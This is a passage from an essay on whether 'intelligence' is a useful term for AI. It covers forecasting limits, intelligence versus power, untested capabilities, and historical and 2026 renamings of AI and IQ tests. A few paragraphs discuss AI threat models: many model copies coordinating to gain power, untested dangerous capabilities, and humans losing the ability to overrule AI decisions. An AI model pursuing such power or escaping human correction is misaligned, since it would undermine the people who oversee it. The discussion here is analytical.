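Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks, and that people are already close to the limit. In Chalmers's terms, these capacities have a low ceiling, so even an enormous increase in G would not raise them much. Experiments could prove the predictions wrong, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience.

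The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes to them the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Those are two different complaints. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them is partly about the word "intelligence". Their claim about forecasting elections would be just as true or false without the word.

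Comparing AI with people who use AI can also hide how little the people contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. The pair plays as well as the program because the program chooses the moves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to be like this, but the theorems that AI has proved since they wrote suggest that research mathematics could become one. If more kinds of work do too, whether the person can still recognise and overrule a bad decision will matter more than how well the pair performs.

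Some definitions of "intelligence" are already close to definitions of "power". In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel adds that by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter's definition is almost the same as Patel's, although under their formula Stalin would count as successful in only one environment.

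Patel concludes that power comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you than from brilliant scheming. Training models to write code therefore may not make them powerful. This is an objection to Chalmers's second premise, with power as H. It also applies to Carlsmith's first property. That property covers only tasks that give significant power, so its link to power is true by definition, but whether research or engineering is such a task is a question of fact. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty.

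Patel's use of this example makes it less reassuring. He says that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire, so a skill may bring power to a group even when it brings none to the group's most gifted members. For AI, the group might be a company with millions of automated workers, and Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else. It might also be thousands of copies of one model. A reader who replied to Patel fears that such copies could work together and combine a great physicist's understanding of nature with a politician's understanding of people. Both Patel and this reader can state their views without the word "intelligence".

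### Capabilities nobody has named

People who warn about machines far more intelligent than humans often worry about abilities that nobody has thought of, which a list of capabilities can't include. If testers check a model for hacking, weapons design and persuasion and find nothing alarming, they have learned little about a fourth danger that nobody has named. A general who listed an enemy's capabilities in 1850 would have thought of cavalry and artillery, but not of intercepting radio messages.

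Strictly speaking, somebody can give the warning without the word "intelligence" by saying, "This model probably has at least one important capability that nobody has tested." Chalmers's H stands for any capacity that G tracks, named or not, and Carlsmith's first property covers any task that gives enough power, including tasks he doesn't list.

A warning about very general AI is easier to restate without the word "intelligence" than the reason for believing it. "It is far more intelligent than us" sounds like a reason but gives no evidence, and people who avoid the word have to supply some. They might show that models that do well on familiar tests usually do well on new kinds of test, or that earlier models often surprised their makers.

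AI developers can't list capabilities that nobody has discovered yet, but they could estimate how many to expect. Insurers do this for accidents that have happened but haven't been reported, setting money aside based on how many late claims came in after earlier years. Developers could count the important capabilities of each past model that people discovered only after its release, and leave a margin of safety for the next one. The estimate might be badly wrong if the next model were very unlike the earlier ones, which is the case people worry about most, but calling that model "superintelligent" would not improve the estimate.

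The word "intelligence" may still have a practical use. If a company's safety plan names four dangerous capabilities, it may be nobody's job to look for a fifth. A vague duty to watch for "dangerous levels of intelligence" might keep somebody looking. But the company could get the same benefit by adding "anything else that would give the system significant power" to the list.

Supporters of lists can also reply by adding "learns new tasks quickly" to the list. A model that can't yet design a virus but could learn to do so in an afternoon is dangerous in a way that a test of its present skills would miss. Carlsmith complains that the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow AI" confuses being able to learn tasks with being able to perform them, and a separate entry for learning would prevent that confusion.

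The entry seems to be intelligence under another name. It is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, and Yudkowsky warned against inventing a new label and using it the same way as the old one.

Whether "learns new tasks quickly" is a general concept depends on how learning turns out to work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no single method may learn efficiently from few examples in every setting. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. Suppose one system needs 20 examples to learn a new card game and 50,000 to learn a new accounting system, while another needs the reverse. "Learns new tasks quickly" would then lump together two capabilities, as Hanson says "intelligence" does. If one system were quicker at both, and at nearly everything else people tried, the phrase would describe something general, and the list of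 specific capabilities would include a general term.

Even then, the new term would be narrower than the old one. A system that knew an enormous amount but had stopped learning would rate poorly under the new term, though many people would call it intelligent. It could also be dangerous, since Carlsmith's argument does not require a system to keep learning after training.

The term would also be easier to test. A safety team could set a threshold, such as learning each of twenty unfamiliar tasks from fewer than 100 examples. The team would still have to choose the tasks, and a model that learned all twenty slowly might learn another quickly.

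## What happened when institutions changed the name

Funding bodies, test publishers and governments have made much bigger changes of vocabulary than adding "learns new tasks quickly" to a company's list of dangers. People have used some of the new names for decades, whereas an experiment like Hou and colleagues' lasts for one reading session. But nobody controls the conditions. An institution that changes a name often changes other things at about the same time, and no matching institution keeps the old name for comparison.

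### "Complex information processing"

The people who met at Dartmouth in 1956 disagreed about what to call their field. In a history of cognitive science quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, Margaret Boden lists cybernetics, automata studies, machine intelligence and artificial intelligence among the candidates. Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing". Many of today's eliminativists would probably have preferred it too, since the phrase describes what a computer does without comparing it to a mind.

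Newell and Simon put the phrase in the title of their 1956 paper on their theorem-proving program, but it did not spread far. McCarthy later said that the conference made his own phrase "dominate the others". He was not a neutral witness, but he had made sure the meeting's official title included his phrase.

The plain name did not make Simon and Newell cautious. In 1958 they wrote that the world now had "machines that think, that learn and that create". They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. They might have made even bolder predictions under the flashier name, but that seems unlikely.

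They also called one of their programs the General Problem Solver (GPS). McDermott, in his 1976 article on names like UNDERSTAND, joked that it should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher". By then, he wrote, "GPS" had become a colourless term for a rather stupid program that solved puzzles. Nobody had renamed the program, but its name impressed people less once they had found out what it could do.

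By 1969 Simon had more or less given up on replacing the term. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* he wrote that his group had also tried "simulation of cognitive processes", but "simulate" can mean "pretend". He thought "artificial intelligence" was here to stay, and that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it".

### Lighthill's three categories

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an independent survey of AI, and it published his report in 1973. Lighthill doubted that AI was one subject. He divided it into three categories:

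- **A, advanced automation:** machines for practical jobs, such as recognising printed characters.
- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system:** programs that test theories about brains and behaviour.
- **B, bridge activity:** mainly building robots, which was supposed to connect the other two.

Lighthill thought that A and C had clear purposes, and that A belonged with engineering and C with psychology and neurobiology. Only robot building joined the two, and it had disappointed him, so he saw little reason to treat the whole as a single field. His argument is close to Machery's against "concept", but Lighthill's categories could affect who got funding.

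McCarthy objected in a review that Lighthill had left out McCarthy's own subject, the study of problem solving in its own right, regardless of its use or whether people do it the same way. If he was right, the middle of the field looked empty partly because none of Lighthill's lettered categories covered this work. Anyone who replaces a general term with a list of specific ones risks a similar omission.

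Support for AI in British universities shrank after Lighthill's report. The report probably contributed, since the council had wanted his advice on what to fund, but researchers at Edinburgh, the main British centre, had also been quarrelling. American military funding for AI fell in the 1970s too, after Congress told the Defense Department in 1969 to pay only for research with a direct military purpose. Lighthill had nothing to do with that. His categories did not replace the name "artificial intelligence" even where the cuts hurt most, and Edinburgh had a Department of Artificial Intelligence from 1974 until the late 1990s.

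### Two decades of narrower names

Funding returned to Britain in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for computing research. One of its main areas was "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that added "intelligent" back to the phrase "knowledge-based systems". Boden says that people invented the original phrase in the "mistaken belief" that it raised fewer philosophical problems than "artificial intelligence". The belief was mistaken because anyone who doubts that a program is intelligent can also doubt that it knows anything.

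Ministers might well have paid for the same work under the old name, because they were worried about Japan, which had begun in 1982 a large national project to build advanced computers.

A longer period of avoiding the term "artificial intelligence" began in the late 1980s, when the market collapsed for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The journalist John Markoff wrote in The New York Times in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. They called their work "machine learning" or "informatics", or named it after the particular problem they were working on, such as speech recognition.

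Researchers' use of narrow names in place of "intelligence" is probably the largest trial that replacement has ever had. They managed without the general term, and speech recognition, translation and spam filtering all improved a great deal. A supporter of exact names could give the names some of the credit, because a researcher who promises better transcription of telephone calls has to report an error rate, while one who promises intelligence can be vaguer. But in the same years computers became much faster, data became more plentiful, and many researchers moved from hand-written rules to statistics, so nobody can say how much the names helped.

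Changing the name did little to protect reputations. Artzi notes that people now mostly treat expert systems as a lesson in empty hype, though neither "expert system" nor "knowledge-based system" contains the term "artificial intelligence". Their bad reputation came from products that disappointed buyers.

Artzi, drawing on an essay by Stephanie Dick, also says that "AI" came back through funding initiatives and communication with the public, and that machine-learning researchers did not adopt it willingly. He thinks this created pressures that shape what the field studies. That is plausible, since a statistician who needs an "AI" grant may choose a problem that sounds more like intelligence, even if their beliefs about machines haven't changed.

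### Intelligence tests with new titles

American test publishers began to drop the word "intelligence" long before the Georgetown center dropped "AI". Robert Thorndike, a son of the Edward Thorndike who had offered a definition of intelligence in 1921, co-wrote the Lorge-Thorndike Intelligence Tests, which came out in 1954. In 1968 he and Elizabeth Hagen published a successor called the Cognitive Abilities Test. Arthur Otis's tests were also renamed in stages, from the Otis Group Intelligence Scale of 1918 to "mental ability" and then to "school ability".

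| Earlier title | Later title | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorge-Thorndike Intelligence Tests | Cognitive Abilities Test | Deviation IQ: average 100, standard deviation 16 | Standard Age Score: average 100, standard deviation 16 |
| Otis-Lennon Mental Ability Test | Otis-Lennon School Ability Test | Deviation IQ: average 100, standard deviation 16 | School Ability Index: average 100, standard deviation 16 |

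The publishers renamed the scores but kept the scale. A child who was one standard deviation above average for her age got 116 both before and after the change, so a teacher who knew what an IQ of 116 meant could read the new score the same way. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, has accepted high scores on both renamed tests for membership.

Some of the content did change. The Lorge-Thorndike tests gave a verbal and a nonverbal score, and the Cognitive Abilities Test added a quantitative one. That was a step towards the separate scores that many of Jensen's critics recommend, and the plural "Abilities" suits it. But the new title didn't necessarily cause the new score, and a publisher can make such a change without dropping "intelligence". The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children kept its name when its publisher replaced its verbal and performance IQs with four narrower scores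 in 2003. The Cognitive Abilities Test had used its new title for more than thirty years before its 2001 edition gave each child a code for the pattern of their scores.

The publishers may have had a commercial motive for changing the name. New York City's schools stopped giving group IQ tests in 1964, after critics argued that the tests were unfair to poor and minority children. A test with a different name might have been easier to sell to a worried school board. This is only a guess from the timing, and Thorndike and Hagen may simply have thought "cognitive abilities" was more accurate.

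The College Board, which owns the main American college entrance test, renamed it twice. It replaced "Scholastic Aptitude Test" with "Scholastic Assessment Test" in the early 1990s, partly because "aptitude" suggested something inborn, and a few years later it announced that the letters SAT no longer stood for anything. In 1994 it also removed the antonym questions and allowed calculators. Meredith Frey and Douglas Detterman found a correlation of 0.82 between g and the scores of 917 people who had taken the test under its first name. Decades later, Gottfredson still counted the test among those that correlate highly with g. So removing "aptitude" doesn't seem to have made it a very different kind of test.

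None of this shows how teachers and parents understood the results, which is what the new titles could most easily have changed. A researcher could find out by giving teachers score reports that are identical except that half are headed "Intelligence Test" and half "Cognitive Abilities Test", and asking how much they expect the child to improve.

There is better evidence about how old associations move to a new word. In 1910 the American psychologist Henry Goddard coined "moron", from a Greek word for "foolish", as a technical term for adults whose test results matched those of children aged about eight to twelve. It soon became an insult. "Mental retardation" later served as a neutral term, until "retarded" became an insult too. People's contempt for those with low scores had survived both changes of vocabulary. In 2010 Congress replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability"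 in many federal laws, and stated that this did not change who was eligible for help. The law may still have spared many people an offensive label, which is a good reason to change a word even if nothing else changes.

### "Super Intelligence"

President Trump's renaming of AI went in the opposite direction from Tucker and Jensen's proposals, keeping "intelligence" and dropping "artificial". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said, "I don't like the name artificial anything." He tried out "supreme intelligence" that December, and in September 2026 he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, about "superior", "extreme" and "supreme". On 22 September he told the United Nations that the name would be "Super Intelligence", or SI, and added, "Let's see if I have any power."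 *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then put that name to a vote against "superior intelligence", and it got 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

A week after the speech, he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, and to "not acknowledge" the old term there. Existing regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are.

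Trump and his staff have given several reasons for the new name. He told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. According to Stanciuc's summary, the White House's fact sheet adds that the old name implies that these tools merely copy human thinking. In the order itself, Trump says that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term. This last claim is historically inaccurate, since the Dartmouth proposal already envisioned machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence.

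The worry about sounding fake to readers has little support in Langer and colleagues' comparison of ten terms, where "artificial intelligence" was rated third-highest for competence. A pollster could test the worry directly by asking half of a sample about "AI" and the other half about "SI".

Observers have suggested other motives. Walker points out that Trump pushed for a new name during protests over data centres and worries about jobs, and Hendrix connects the push with Trump's wish to look dominant. Either may be right, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell.

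The order applies "Super Intelligence" to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and influences a real or virtual environment through its predictions, recommendations or decisions. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the law firm Wiley (2026) advised its clients that the terminology had changed but the range of technologies covered by federal law had not. A program that reads handwritten addresses and decides which bin a letter goes into would therefore seem to qualify as "Super Intelligence", a name that overstates its abilities much more than "artificial intelligence" may have.

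### A name that was already taken

Reporters noticed at once that "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called it an existing term of art. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate. People still use the word in its older sense, for something like Good's ultraintelligent machine. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quoted a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans "in every field".

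The overlap could cause trouble in a law. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence. If a court applied the order's definition to such a ban, the ban would cover the program that sorts letters. An official who wants to warn about Good's machine in a federal report also needs a new phrase, because the obvious word now also covers much simpler programs. Chalmers worried that barring a word sometimes leaves people unable to state a disagreement, and redefining a word already in use can have the same effect.

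Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of SI for Congress. He could reduce the problem by limiting the term to the most capable systems, but agencies would then need a name for the others, and "artificial intelligence" would be the natural choice.

Some of the old associations moved to the new name quickly. On 13 November a communications failure grounded every flight in the country, and a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether it might be related to AI. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here," and then said that nobody could rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking, but either way the correction did not remove the suspicion that AI was involved. In early December Trump said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful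 with it. A name meant to sound impressive may also make people more nervous, though one remark is weak evidence of that.

### Who went along

Several technology executives took up the name. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX, as SpaceXSI. Mark Zuckerberg used the term when he presented Meta's quarterly results, and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended it in an interview. Leading executives also signed a separate SI accord on the day of the order, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Federal decisions matter greatly to all of these companies, so their leaders had reasons to please the president whether or not they found the new name more accurate. Zuckerberg's use of the term is weak evidence that he was following Trump, because Meta had already named a laboratory after superintelligence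 in 2025.

On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) described the order as "declaring the obvious". The same announcement covered new laws with more practical effect, including one that stops employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss a worker. That law would protect workers just as well if it used "SI" or "automated system" instead.

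Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted that from 2027 members of Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence in general. He would reserve it for large language models that have reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence in the older sense. This restriction would give the two terms different meanings again.

Even the executive branch has found the change difficult. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"* that the White House still had a website called AI.gov that day. The menu on the web page for the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) about the new name lists "Lead the World in AI" among the administration's top priorities. The order has no penalty for using the old term.

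Two months later Giella found that officials had mostly complied, but that several large departments used both terms on their websites. The State Department called an agreement on technology supply chains its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times later on the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS).

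The government is also issuing policy under the new name. A Super Intelligence Task Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has issued guidance on how companies should comply with the law when using AI. The guidance may well change what companies do, but the government could have issued it under either name.

For people outside the government, the most definite result so far is extra work. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that organisations may have to manage two vocabularies, because federal documents will use "SI" while statutes, state laws and contracts continue to use "AI". Suppose a hospital in California buys a program that reads X-rays. The hospital might have to state on a federal form whether it uses SI and on a state form whether it uses AI, while the supplier might promise in its contract that the program's "AI features" meet certain standards.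 The hospital's lawyer would have to check whether all three terms cover the program. For now they probably do, but if Congress adopts a narrower definition of SI, the lawyer will have to check again.
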